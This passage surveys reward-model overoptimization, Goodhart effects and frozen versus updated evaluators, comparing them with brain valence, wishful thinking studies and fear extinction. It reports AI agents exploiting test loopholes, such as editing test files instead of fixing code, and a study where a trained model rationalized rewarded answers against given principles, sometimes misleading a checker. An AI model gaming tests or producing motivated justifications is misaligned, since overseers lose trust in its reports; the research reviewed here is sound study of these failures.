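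An agent that keeps acting is also protected because, if it overrates an action, it will try the action and discover the error. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents at the same time on the same data from a simulated hopping robot. One agent controlled the robot and generated the data, while the other only learned from the record and could not test its estimates. The second agent did much worse in every trial. When the record came from an expert, the learner soon began to prefer actions the expert had never taken, because its critic had extrapolated high values for them, and those values grew without limit.

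*SMAC* (2026) calls errors in value estimation the main problem that methods for this *offline* learning try to overcome. Most of these methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions, exclude unrecorded actions from the learning target, or lower the critic's estimates for them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that taking the maximum favors overrated actions, and that in offline learning those actions may also lie outside the data.

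When RLHF uses PPO, the critic is less exposed to this bias because it estimates how well the current policy will do and doesn't take a maximum over actions. The frozen reward model is more like the offline critic, since no person judges the policy's new answers.

### The KL penalty and heavy-tailed errors

The usual protection is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy moved less far from its starting point, but its gold score at that distance was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

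*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as its size grows. A policy can then raise its average score by giving a few answers with enormous scores and otherwise behaving as before.

If the policy raises the share of answers that score above t to 1/t, those answers alone contribute at least 1 to its average score. The resulting KL divergence from the original policy depends on how common those answers were originally. The table compares a heavy tail, where the original probability of a score above t was 1/t³, with a light tail, where it was e^−t.

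| Score t | New share of answers above t | KL cost with a heavy tail | KL cost with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the same improvement in average score requires less and less KL divergence as the policy targets more extreme answers. The policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence, while the true quality of its answers stays about where it began. With the light tail, the required divergence doesn't shrink, so the KL penalty still limits the policy to some extent.

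Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the reference policy and gain only about 0.02 in reward. They couldn't search all possible texts, and later reward models may differ. An upper limit on reward would remove the danger from heavy tails, and Higuchi and colleagues assume one in their analysis. But a limit can distort a task whose real stakes are extreme. If developers limited the reward of a stock-trading agent, the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

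Light-tailed errors can also do lasting harm if they depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that they do none if they are independent of it, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, probably because the errors weren't independent. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones (between −1 and 1). About one answer in 800 will be middling but score above 6, while only about one in a billion will deserve a score that high. A policy that looks for the highest scores will therefore find mediocre answers, even though the evaluator is unbiased and scores excellent answers correctly.

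### Learned evaluators and written tests

Agents also exploit rules that people wrote. Kwa and colleagues mention an agent that got a high score in a racing video game without finishing the course. The scoring rule worked as programmed, but its designers had chosen the wrong rule. Much of the cheating that researchers observed in AI agents in 2026 involved written checks, such as software tests. These checks are common now that they have replaced reward models in much of training.

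Those incidents involved loopholes in tests, which differ from the reward-model errors behind Gao and colleagues' curves, so they don't confirm the curves. A reward model's errors come from limited data and extrapolation. More comparisons and a larger network reduce them, and they tend to get worse as the policy moves away from familiar text. More data doesn't shrink a loophole in a test, but a programmer who notices it may be able to close it in one line. An agent may also need to change only a few of its usual steps to exploit a loophole, for example by editing a test file instead of fixing the program. In that case, limiting its distance from the original policy would offer little protection.

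An artificial sweetener exploits an animal's innate signal itself, because it tastes sweet without containing sugar. This resembles a loophole in a written test. A plan that seems wonderful in imagination but is disappointing in reality exploits a learned evaluator. The results on reward models and critics apply to this second case.

### A planner that searches for highly rated thoughts

In Byrnes's account, the brain proposes thoughts and keeps those with high valence. A brain-like agent that works this way does something close to best-of-n sampling, with its own valence guess as the proxy. Its chosen plans should turn out worse than expected on average, because selection favors plans whose valence it overestimated. The gap should be widest when it has compared many plans of similar merit. If the valence guess also extrapolates badly, more thinking could eventually produce worse plans.

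The bias could build up over time, as it does in Q-learning. When Byrnes's hardwired circuitry defers to the predictor, the valence of the next thought becomes the training target for the current one. The agent chose that next thought partly for its high rating, so the target should be too high on average, and the excess would pass back along the chain of thoughts until an override corrects it. Nobody has simulated this, and Byrnes's circuit may have features that limit it. An agent that stays in defer-to-predictor mode for longer should be more vulnerable, because its plans contain more choices between corrections.

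Acting on a plan provides some of the protection that Fujimoto and colleagues' second agent lacked. A person who overrates a restaurant will go there and find out that it's worse than they expected. This kind of correction works badly for plans that are expensive, slow or impossible to undo. It also doesn't correct underestimates, since the agent never tries the options it underrates. And if the mistake is in an upstream predictor, the experience may not correct it, for the same reason that uneventful encounters with hidden spiders needn't remove the fear of them.

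The pressure such a planner applies depends on how many options it compares. Choosing the best of five ways to spend a weekend gives a KL divergence of only about 0.8 from a person's ordinary ideas, while an artificial planner might choose from a million, for a divergence of about 12.8. People's habits of thought also change, because thoughts that felt good come to mind more easily later. This is closer to reinforcement learning, in which each step starts from where the last one ended and the distance can keep growing. No known part of the brain works like the KL penalty by comparing present thoughts with a frozen copy of earlier ones, though having many separate predictors may limit the damage. The pressure can also affect beliefs, as in wishful thinking, when a person changes what they believe to make a thought more pleasant.

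These predictions come from mathematics and machine learning, and animal research has hardly tested them. An experiment like Gao and colleagues' needs a true score, a separate reading of the evaluator's score and a way to vary how hard the agent searches. Researchers can't easily count the plans a rat considers, and they can't freeze its evaluator during the search because the rat learns from every outcome. Most conditioning experiments also offer only a few stimuli, chosen by the experimenter, so the animal has very little to search through. With two equally good levers, selection inflates the winner's estimate by only about half a standard deviation of the estimation error.

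Hanson's pigeon experiment comes fairly close to measuring the effect of optimization pressure. The pigeons pecked most at a color that had never brought them food, so the color their evaluator rated highest was outside its training. To measure the effect directly, a researcher could fix the real payoff of every color in advance, train birds on a few of them, and then let different groups choose once from two, ten or fifty colors. If the birds' evaluators behave like reward models, the payoff of the chosen color should rise at first and then fall as the number of colors grows, while the birds peck at their favorites more and more eagerly.

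## Wishful thinking and motivated reasoning as optimization of one's own evaluations

A person waiting for a medical test result will find good news more pleasant to picture than bad news. If the brain keeps thoughts partly because it rates them as good, the pleasant picture will tend to stay in mind longer, and the person may become more confident of good news than the evidence warrants. This is an optimization account of *wishful thinking*, which means believing something because it would be nice if it were true. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines *motivated reasoning*, a broader term, as the tendency to arrive at the conclusions one wants.

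People also have some voluntary control over what they look at, what they try to remember and how they interpret something ambiguous. In Byrnes's theory, valence guides those choices as it guides any other action. A person can therefore come to favor thoughts with high valence whether or not they are true, much as a policy comes to favor answers that a reward model overrates.

### Separate training for beliefs and desires

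Something must limit this drift, because nobody spends the day opening an empty wallet in the hope that it has filled with cash. Byrnes, who uses this example in his post *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), proposes that the brain trains beliefs and desires with different signals. Prediction errors correct beliefs, which are part of a world model that predicts sensory input, while reward trains desires. A person who looks into the wallet and sees no money will update the belief, however much they wanted the money to be there.

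Reward can still affect beliefs indirectly, because people's decisions influence what they see. Byrnes imagines someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They can't decide to believe it, but they can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking about how they chose them. Their world model then learns the belief from the stories in the ordinary way.

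Suppose half of a restaurant's reviews are favorable. A diner who has already booked a table reads every favorable review but skips three out of four unfavorable ones. For every 100 reviews, the diner reads 50 favorable and 12.5 unfavorable ones, so a predictor trained on them will settle at 80% favorable. That matches the reviews the diner read, but it is 30 percentage points higher than the restaurant's actual share. Reading more reviews in the same way won't correct the error.

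Foresight can make the problem worse. People learn from experience that engaging seriously with a good argument against one of their beliefs may make them start to doubt that belief. If doubt is unpleasant, perhaps because their friends would disapprove, the plan to read the argument becomes unpleasant too, and they don't read it.

### Looking for flaws in one's own plans

In Byrnes's account of how this could work during brainstorming, someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the thought "and then the coconut is open" in mind while looking for steps that could lead there. The pleasant ending raises the valence of every thought along the way, so the search continues. Someone checking a widget they designed has to keep "and then the widget fails" in mind, which lowers the valence of the whole search.

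Byrnes treats valence as roughly additive. Suppose a designer finds it mildly interesting to work through a possible flaw in a plan, which contributes 0.3, but the thought of failure contributes −1. The total is −0.7, so the designer soon thinks about something else. If the designer also takes pride in finding flaws, which adds 0.9, the total is 0.2 and the search continues. Byrnes recommends making it less unpleasant to be wrong and attaching good feelings to the habit of checking. Companies sometimes assign the search for flaws to a separate team whose members want the plan to fail.

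Anxious people don't fit this pattern. A parent whose child is late coming home may imagine an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, though they want none of these things. Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample and attributes it to *involuntary attention*. Anxiety, like a bad itch, forces a person to keep thinking about it, so one unpleasant thought gives way to another on the same subject. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. The theory can now explain dwelling on good news by valence and dwelling on bad news by involuntary attention, so researchers would need independent evidence of which one was operating.

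Byrnes also notes that people rarely deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella. If they are wrong, they get wet, so they learn to check through reinforcement learning. A mistaken political opinion usually has no such immediate consequence for the person who holds it.

### What reward can still select

Byrnes's February 2026 post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* returns to the separation of beliefs and desires. It discusses systems whose reward depends partly on their internal states, such as a person who feels compassion when thinking of a distant friend's suffering. Reward changes the person's desires but doesn't directly change the beliefs on which the reward depends, so it puts no direct pressure on the world model to represent the friend's suffering in a way that the innate circuits fail to recognize.

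On February 13 he added the correction that reward can also select among existing thoughts. Suppose someone doesn't feel like visiting a sick friend. As they decide to stay home, they might think "I'd be letting her down" or "she probably needs to rest". The second thought feels better, so it will come to mind more easily next time. Reward can also strengthen a thought that only partly avoids the bad feeling, and the person may then move in small steps toward thoughts that avoid more of it. But reward can't directly create a comfortable thought that the world model doesn't already contain.

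In the discussion below the post, Byrnes suggests that many autistic adults direct their attention in ways that avoid overwhelming innate reactions, such as the reaction to eye contact, but still understand when someone is angry. He doesn't cite an experiment, but the suggestion illustrates how a belief could stay accurate while no longer producing the usual feeling.

The correction leaves less protection than the original argument implied. An adult has so many thoughts available that, for many conclusions, at least one will be a comfortable justification. The protection should be strongest when the evidence allows few interpretations. This agrees with Kunda (1990), who argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people can reach a conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Kunda proposed that motivation biases which memories and beliefs people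 retrieve, how they combine them and how strictly they judge them.

### Learning from good and bad news

A well-known experiment seemed to show that people learn more from good news than from bad. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 people to estimate their chances of 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw the average risk for someone like them, and later they estimated their own risk again. For example, a person who puts their cancer risk at 40% and learns that the average is 30% might lower the estimate to 31%, while a person who starts at 10% and sees the same average might raise it only to 14%.

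The coefficient linking error size to revision size was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news, and it was higher for good news in all 19 participants. The participants remembered both kinds of news equally well. In brain scans, activity in part of the right frontal cortex appeared to track bad news less closely in the more optimistic participants, though 19 people is a small sample for comparing individuals.

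Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the asymmetry is a statistical artifact. They found no evidence of optimistic updating in their own five experiments.

A rational person could seem biased. Suppose a nonsmoker thinks the average risk of a disease is 40% and their own is 25%, and then learns that the average is 30%. Sharot and colleagues would have counted this as bad news, because 30% is higher than 25%. But the average is lower than the nonsmoker thought, so their estimate of their own risk should fall too. The nonsmoker's odds were half the average odds (0.33 compared with 0.67), and half the new average odds of 0.43 is about 0.21, a risk of 18%. A rational person would therefore lower their estimate, and the researchers would have recorded a failure to learn from bad news.

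The dispute has continued. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) attributes the results of Shah and colleagues to faults in the design and statistics of their experiments. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017), 27 participants revised their estimates by 1.08 points more after good news than after bad, whereas under Bayes' rule they would have revised them by 0.93 points less after good news. On the other side, *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) controlled for statistical artifacts in five studies of how people compare their own risks with other people's. It found no remaining optimism, and in two of the studies people overestimated the chance of severe events. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* found that people often revised their beliefs too little.

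Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested neutral events, for which nobody should have a preference, and still found an apparent asymmetry in a combined sample of 300 people. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, found none in 100 new participants, who judged events such as buying laundry detergent within two weeks. They also reanalyzed the data from all four of Burton and colleagues' experiments and concluded that it showed no bias either. That conclusion is too strong, because one of the four methods they list showed a clear asymmetry in the combined data and the other three came close (p = 0.06 or 0.07), although most of the effect came from the first experiment.

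Such studies can't settle whether wishes affect beliefs, because participants know different things about the events. A better experiment would keep the evidence the same and vary only what people have reason to hope for.

### Judging patterns under threat

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In each trial, participants saw one of two kinds of pattern and had to say which it was. In the simplest task, a striped patch, tilted left or right, appeared for 0.15 seconds. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds, and the other meant safety. The researchers varied which direction was dangerous. Participants' answers had no effect on the shock, and correct answers could earn them money, so they did best by being accurate.

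People who wanted to believe they were safe would be expected to make more mistakes on patterns that meant danger than on patterns that meant safety. Engelmann and colleagues therefore measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. In the later experiments, the threat was losing money.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Possible outcome | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
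|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether more dots are red or blue | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, loss group | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of £0.50 | About 14 |
| 5, gain group | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Gain of £0.50 | About −5 |

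Across the first four experiments, participants were right about 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. Guessing gives 50%, so the threat reduced their advantage over chance by almost a third. In the first experiment they also stated how confident they were, under a payment rule that made honesty the best strategy. Their confidence showed a similar bias, which suggests they believed their answers.

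The bias was larger for difficult patterns in all four experiments. With the electric shock, it was 2.4 points for the easiest patterns and about 8 for the hardest. This fits Kunda's limit, since a clear pattern leaves little room for a comfortable interpretation.

Money had less influence. People responded more slowly and reported concentrating harder when the bonus was up to 200 times larger, but their wishful thinking didn't fall significantly overall. The dot task gave people up to 40 seconds, long enough to count the dots. Participants who sometimes counted showed less wishful thinking when the bonus was high. The 36 who said they always counted showed little wishful thinking, presumably because they usually knew the answer.

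Participants didn't learn after each trial whether they had been right, so they had little opportunity to learn to be accurate through reinforcement. This may explain why the bonus didn't help as much as Byrnes's umbrella example might suggest.

### Rival explanations

A more favorable view of wishful thinking treats pleasant anticipation as a real payoff. In a model by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, people choose their beliefs by weighing the pleasure of optimism against the cost of the bad decisions it causes. Wishful thinking is then worth having, whereas in Byrnes's account it is mainly a side effect of using valence to choose thoughts. Engelmann and colleagues adapted the model to their experiment and derived the amount of wishful thinking, W:

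W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Z is how bad the shock or loss is, q is the probability of that shock or loss after a threatening pattern, and σ is how much the anticipation itself hurts. M is the prize for accuracy. λ is the mental effort needed to distort a belief, and this effort is greater when the evidence is clear.

The model correctly predicts more wishful thinking when the evidence is ambiguous. But it also predicts that wishful thinking falls as M rises and grows as Z rises, and neither effect was clear in the data. Multiplying Z by 50 should multiply W by 50, yet raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 increased wishful thinking by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The larger loss may not have felt 50 times as bad, since average anxiety rose only from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale. Engelmann and colleagues suggest instead that self-deception carries no penalty up to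 a limit set by the evidence and is impossible beyond it.

Another explanation is that people may deceive themselves because it helps them persuade others. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Schwardmann and van der Weele as evidence that the desire to persuade does lead to self-deception. Byrnes thinks this explanation is probably right to some extent. But the participants who judged patterns had nobody to persuade, so it can't easily account for those results unless people tend to deceive themselves even when it's of no use to them.

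Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't explain the results either. A Bayesian who knew that safe and threatening patterns were equally common would judge both with the same accuracy.

The pattern experiments are therefore good evidence that wishes can affect beliefs under threat, but they don't favor Byrnes's mechanism. His account has trouble explaining the results on loss size, because it implies that a worse prospect should be easier to drop from mind. It also has trouble with gains. Participants should have found it more pleasant to see a pattern that meant a gain, yet they leaned slightly the other way. Engelmann and colleagues suspect hedging, since someone who answers "no gain" may at least earn the accuracy bonus if the gain doesn't come. The reversal was small and not statistically significant among participants who described themselves as risk-loving, which supports this explanation.

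More anxious participants tended to show slightly more wishful thinking, though the relationship was weak. This is also puzzling, because if anxiety held their attention on the threat, as Byrnes proposes for the worried parent, they should have seen danger more often.

The experiments also barely tested control over what one sees, the loophole that Byrnes considers most important. The bias was largest with a single brief flash, when participants had almost no control over what they saw, and smaller in the dot task, when they could look for as long as they liked. A study could test the loophole by letting some participants choose which evidence to examine while others saw a fixed selection.

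### Language models that justify what training rewarded

In language models, reward can change the reasoning itself. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to write out its reasoning before answering. In most of their experiments, the model recommended one of two options, and its reward depended on which it chose, for example the safer or the riskier one. In another, it earned reward for complying with harmful requests. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and training favored the highest-scoring response over the lowest. After up to ten rounds of training, the researchers gave the model written principles that called for the opposite behavior.

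As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly reinterpreted them to fit the choice that training had rewarded. In one case, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate benefit, reasoning in part that it might not need the later one in a year.

A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 for fully genuine to 5 for fully motivated, and its ratings rose during training. One of the researchers rated 50 examples, matching Gemini's rating exactly on 27 and to within one point on 46. The justifications could sometimes mislead a small model that checked whether the answers followed the principles.

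Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could faithfully report reasoning that was biased toward a particular conclusion from the start. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looks for motivated reasoning in a model's internal activity before and after it writes its reasoning, which could help show whether the conclusion came first.

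These models lack the protection that Byrnes attributes to the brain. Reward changed the same networks that produced the reasoning and the answers. The models had earlier learned to predict text, but during this training they had no separate stream of prediction errors to correct their reasoning the way that looking inside a wallet corrects a mistaken belief about its contents.

The results still don't show a model searching for thoughts that it rates highly. Training had made one answer more likely, and the model may just have produced reasons to go with it, as people do in much of the writing it learned from. In most experiments, the prompt also encouraged this by asking the model for its own view of the right answer before it went through the principles. When Howe and Carroll told the models only to follow the principles, the models complied more often, but in most settings compliance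 still declined over training. The researchers ran each experiment only once, on a single small model, with training data that conflicted entirely with the later principles. The effect could be much weaker in ordinary training.

Byrnes expects some motivated reasoning in any AI that can direct its own thinking and choose what to learn from, even if its beliefs and desires have separate training signals. He also expects a sufficiently capable AI to notice that accurate beliefs are useful and to develop habits that counter the bias, as people learn to carry an umbrella even when they hope it won't rain. But people develop such habits mainly where mistakes have quick and obvious consequences. A brain-like agent could become very accurate about engineering, where bad designs soon fail, and remain self-serving about whether its plans are fair to others.

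## Continual correction in brains and frozen reward models in AI

Innate signals correct an animal's predictions throughout its life. If a restaurant's new cook makes worse risotto, the first bite produces a prediction error, and a regular diner's enthusiasm fades within a few visits. A standard reward model gets no such corrections. Developers train it on human comparisons, freeze it and then train a policy against it for thousands of steps without checking whether people would still agree with its scores.

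### An early test of a frozen reward predictor

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared continuing feedback with feedback that stopped early. Its agents played Atari games or controlled simulated robots without seeing the score. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A reward predictor learned from these choices while the agent trained to maximize the predicted reward, and new clips continued to come from the agent's latest behavior. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

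The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. In these tests, a program replaced the human judge and chose according to the true score, so human error can't explain the results. In one version, the predictor learned only from clips gathered at the beginning of training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they repeated the same moves in extremely long rallies.

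A likely reason is that a beginner at Pong misses most balls and rarely scores, so early clips contain much more evidence that missing is bad than that scoring is good. Once the agent stops missing, it spends its time in long rallies, which were rare in the predictor's training data. If feedback continues, the judge sees those rallies too and can prefer the clips in which the agent wins a point.

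Christiano and colleagues still collected labels fastest at the start. They halved the rate each time the length of training doubled, so they collected about the same number of labels during each doubling. In the Atari games, they also trained the predictor a little before the agent began learning, to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained predictor.

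The Pong result probably overstates the danger for chatbots. The agents began with random behavior and had to change almost completely, with no KL penalty to keep them close to a sensible starting point. A chatbot already writes well when this stage of training begins. The result may be more relevant to a young animal, which still has much more of its behavior to learn.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

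Developers can also correct a reward model between rounds of training. In iterated RLHF, they collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and optimize the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judges. The proxy reward models trained on its labels had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO.

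In the first round, the true score rose and then collapsed, as it had in the original gold-model experiments. It turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had a positive true score at that divergence.

The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The fourth round's model had four times as much data as the first, so part of the improvement could have come from having more data. But reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, so fresh data helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

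Retraining the reward model helped less after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. In every round, the proxy's scores and the true scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the answers in the latest comparisons. More rounds might not end this divergence. Wolf and colleagues point to a proof that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model, but it applies only if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. With PPO, a small change in the reward can alter the policy a lot.

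Overoptimized policies were also hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite the newer reward models. The policy's answers had become too uniform, so a better reward model had little to select from. Starting each round partway between the old and new policies worked better but couldn't fix the worst runs. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable method.

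An animal doesn't have that option and has to continue from its present habits, as the least successful policies did. But every meal or fall can correct it, so it has less time to go wrong between corrections.

### Evaluators that change along with the policy

Several methods from 2026 update the evaluator during policy training instead of at the end of a round, and they get their corrections from very different sources.

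In Huang and colleagues' method, the reward model takes the policy's internal activity as input along with its answers, and a small part of the reward model changes at every training step. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons labeled by a language model rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. On AlpacaEval 2, the resulting policies had win rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher than policies trained by the same algorithm with a frozen reward model.

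However, the method uses no new human judgments. For each prompt, the reward model is trained to prefer the answer it already scored highest over the one it scored lowest. This resembles Byrnes's defer-to-predictor mode, in which the predictor's own output becomes its target. If the reward model already overrates apologies, an apologetic answer is likely to score highest, and the update will strengthen the mistake. The gain in accuracy shows that the reward model improved on ordinary answers, but not that it would recover from a mistake the policy had learned to exploit.

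Value models also need to change because the outcome they predict depends on the policy. The one in Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, estimates the chance that a partly written solution will end in a correct answer. The same half-written proof might succeed 30% of the time with a weak policy and 80% of the time with a stronger one, so even a perfect value model would become outdated as the policy improved. Reward models predict people's preferences, which don't change just because a chatbot does, but a frozen reward model becomes less reliable because the policy starts producing answers that expose its errors.

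The method updates the value model with recent attempts that a program has marked right or wrong, so the model keeps receiving ground truth. With a 0.6-billion-parameter base model, the method scored 39.1 out of 100 on a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, while two earlier methods scored 27.8 and 25.4. That comparison mainly measures the effect of a better training target, so it can't show how much the updates helped.

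Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. A model can make the right choice half the time by guessing, and even among leading models, roughly 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. The researchers therefore reused critiques that people had already written, giving a model extra reward when its critique made the same main points.

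Few datasets include human critiques, so a second reward model learned to predict this extra reward where human critiques were missing. It kept learning as the first model's critiques changed, and the method worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data. One stored human critique can help correct any number of the model's new critiques, because a language model can compare them without asking the person again. But that language model is also a learned evaluator, and the one the researchers chose was right about 86% of the time in a check on 49 examples.

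### How a moving reference compounds a fixed reward

Some training methods also update the reference policy, the model from which the KL penalty measures distance, because a fixed reference becomes a poor guide once the policy has changed a lot. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when the reference changes but the reward stays the same. The paper studies image generators, but the mathematics also applies to language models.

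As in the earlier formula, one round of training ideally multiplies the reference probability of each output x by e^(r(x)/β). If the resulting policy becomes the next reference, the next round multiplies by the same factor again. After K rounds,

p_K(x) ∝ p₀(x) × e^(K r(x)/β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with a KL penalty a tenth as strong. Zhu and colleagues call this *accumulated tilting*.

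In the earlier example, 1% of answers were strange and scored 2 when they should have scored −1, while ordinary answers scored 0. With β = 1, the share of strange answers changes as follows.

| Round | Strange answers with a fixed reference | Strange answers with a moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 36% |
| 3 | 7% | 80% |
| 4 | 7% | 97% |

Suppose the developers then correct the reward model, so that strange answers get −1. With the fixed reference, one more round reduces their share to about 0.4%, because the policy starts from the original probabilities. With the moving reference, each faulty round multiplied the odds of a strange answer by e², and each round with the corrected model divides them by only e, so undoing four faulty rounds takes eight corrected ones.

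The derivation assumes that every round reaches the exact optimum. Many methods move the reference only part of the way toward the new policy, which slows the effect without stopping it. The experiments show a similar problem. When the reward was for legible text in images, two earlier methods raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.97. But on other prompts, an automated estimate of how much people would like the models' images fell from 0.87 to −0.81 for one method and −0.64 for the other. Zhu and colleagues' own method produced plain words on flat backgrounds when they let the reference move quickly.

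The proposed remedy is a second penalty that ties the policy to the original model. The full method reached a text accuracy of 0.92 and kept the preference estimate at 0.87. One of the earlier methods also avoided the drop when it used a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image.

The brain has no known counterpart to this penalty, so it resembles a policy with a moving reference. The effects of a lasting error in its evaluator could build up in the same way, so the brain depends heavily on corrections to the evaluator.

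### Why extinguished fears return

Those corrections are often incomplete. A rat that has learned to fear a tone paired with a shock will gradually stop fearing it if the tone keeps playing without the shock. Psychologists call this *extinction*. Research by the psychologist Mark Bouton and others shows that the fear often comes back, which suggests that extinction doesn't simply erase the old prediction.

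A rat that learned to fear a tone in one box and lost that fear in another may fear the tone again when it returns to the first box or enters a third. The fear can also return after a delay, or after a single shock without the tone. Bouton concluded that extinction leaves much of the original learning in place and adds new learning that depends on the context. He treats the passage of time as a change of context, which would explain why the fear can return after a delay.

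The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows one way that fear could return outside the room where it was extinguished. Suppose the tone starts with a strength of 1, and extinction takes place in a new room with a strength of 0. If the tone and the room are equally noticeable, each error changes their strengths by the same amount, so the tone falls to 0.5 while the room falls to −0.5. The total in that room is 0 and the rat is calm, but elsewhere the tone still produces half the original fear. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bouton and his colleagues generally found no sign that the room itself was calming. Bouton argued that the context instead determines which of the tone's two meanings the animal retrieves.

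Keeping the old learning can be useful, since the tone may still predict a shock in the first box. Wolf and colleagues likewise got their best results by keeping old comparisons alongside new ones. The animal has difficulty because the fear usually carries over to new places more readily than the extinction does.

### The boy on the ladder

Extinction requires evidence that the fear is wrong, but a predictor that triggers the reaction it predicts can keep that evidence from registering. Suppose someone with a phobia sees a harmless garden spider, and their predictor outputs 0.8 for bodily arousal. The hardwired circuitry receives no independent evidence, so it follows the prediction and the person's heart races. The predictor's target is then also 0.8, so its error is zero and the fear stays the same.

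In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes connects this to "trapped priors", the essayist Scott Alexander's 2021 term for expectations so strong that experience no longer corrects them. The brain has no ground truth signal that garden spiders are harmless, so a fear of them might survive thousands of encounters. The mechanism that preserves a sensible fear of hidden spiders could also preserve this pointless one.

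Byrnes's example of an escape from this trap comes from the psychiatrist David Burns. In high school, Burns wanted to join the stage crew for the musical *Brigadoon* but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher put a 12-foot ladder in the middle of the stage, with nothing nearby to hold, and told him to stand on top until the fear went away. Burns was still in a panic after about ten minutes, but a few minutes later the fear suddenly vanished, and he went on to enjoy working near the ceiling.

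On Byrnes's account, very little changed while Burns stood there, so his fear kept confirming the predictor's forecast of fear. After about 15 minutes in which nothing happened, the circuitry overrode the predictor and returned his heart rate and stress hormones to normal. The predictor was still forecasting fear, but its target was now calm, which finally gave it a large error to learn from.

The circuit can also explain why the change was so sudden. Suppose the predictor's output was 0.8, the override set the target to 0, and each update moved the output halfway to the target. With an update every 0.3 seconds, the output would fall below 0.001 after ten updates, or three seconds. When the override ended, the predictor's output, now near 0, would become its own target, so the calm would persist through the same feedback that had sustained the fear.

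This is one man's memory of his own cure, and Byrnes fitted the explanation to it afterward. The circuit also suggests that the trap works reliably only while the situation stays the same. When a frightened climber comes down, the calm on the ground becomes the target for the fear felt a moment earlier. Repeated short climbs should therefore reduce the fear too, as in gradual therapies. That makes it harder to explain how a fear of spiders could survive thousands of ordinary encounters, since each ends with the spider out of sight. And if Bouton is right, a cure on one stage might not carry over to a cliff, so practicing in several places would be wise.

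### Three limits on correction

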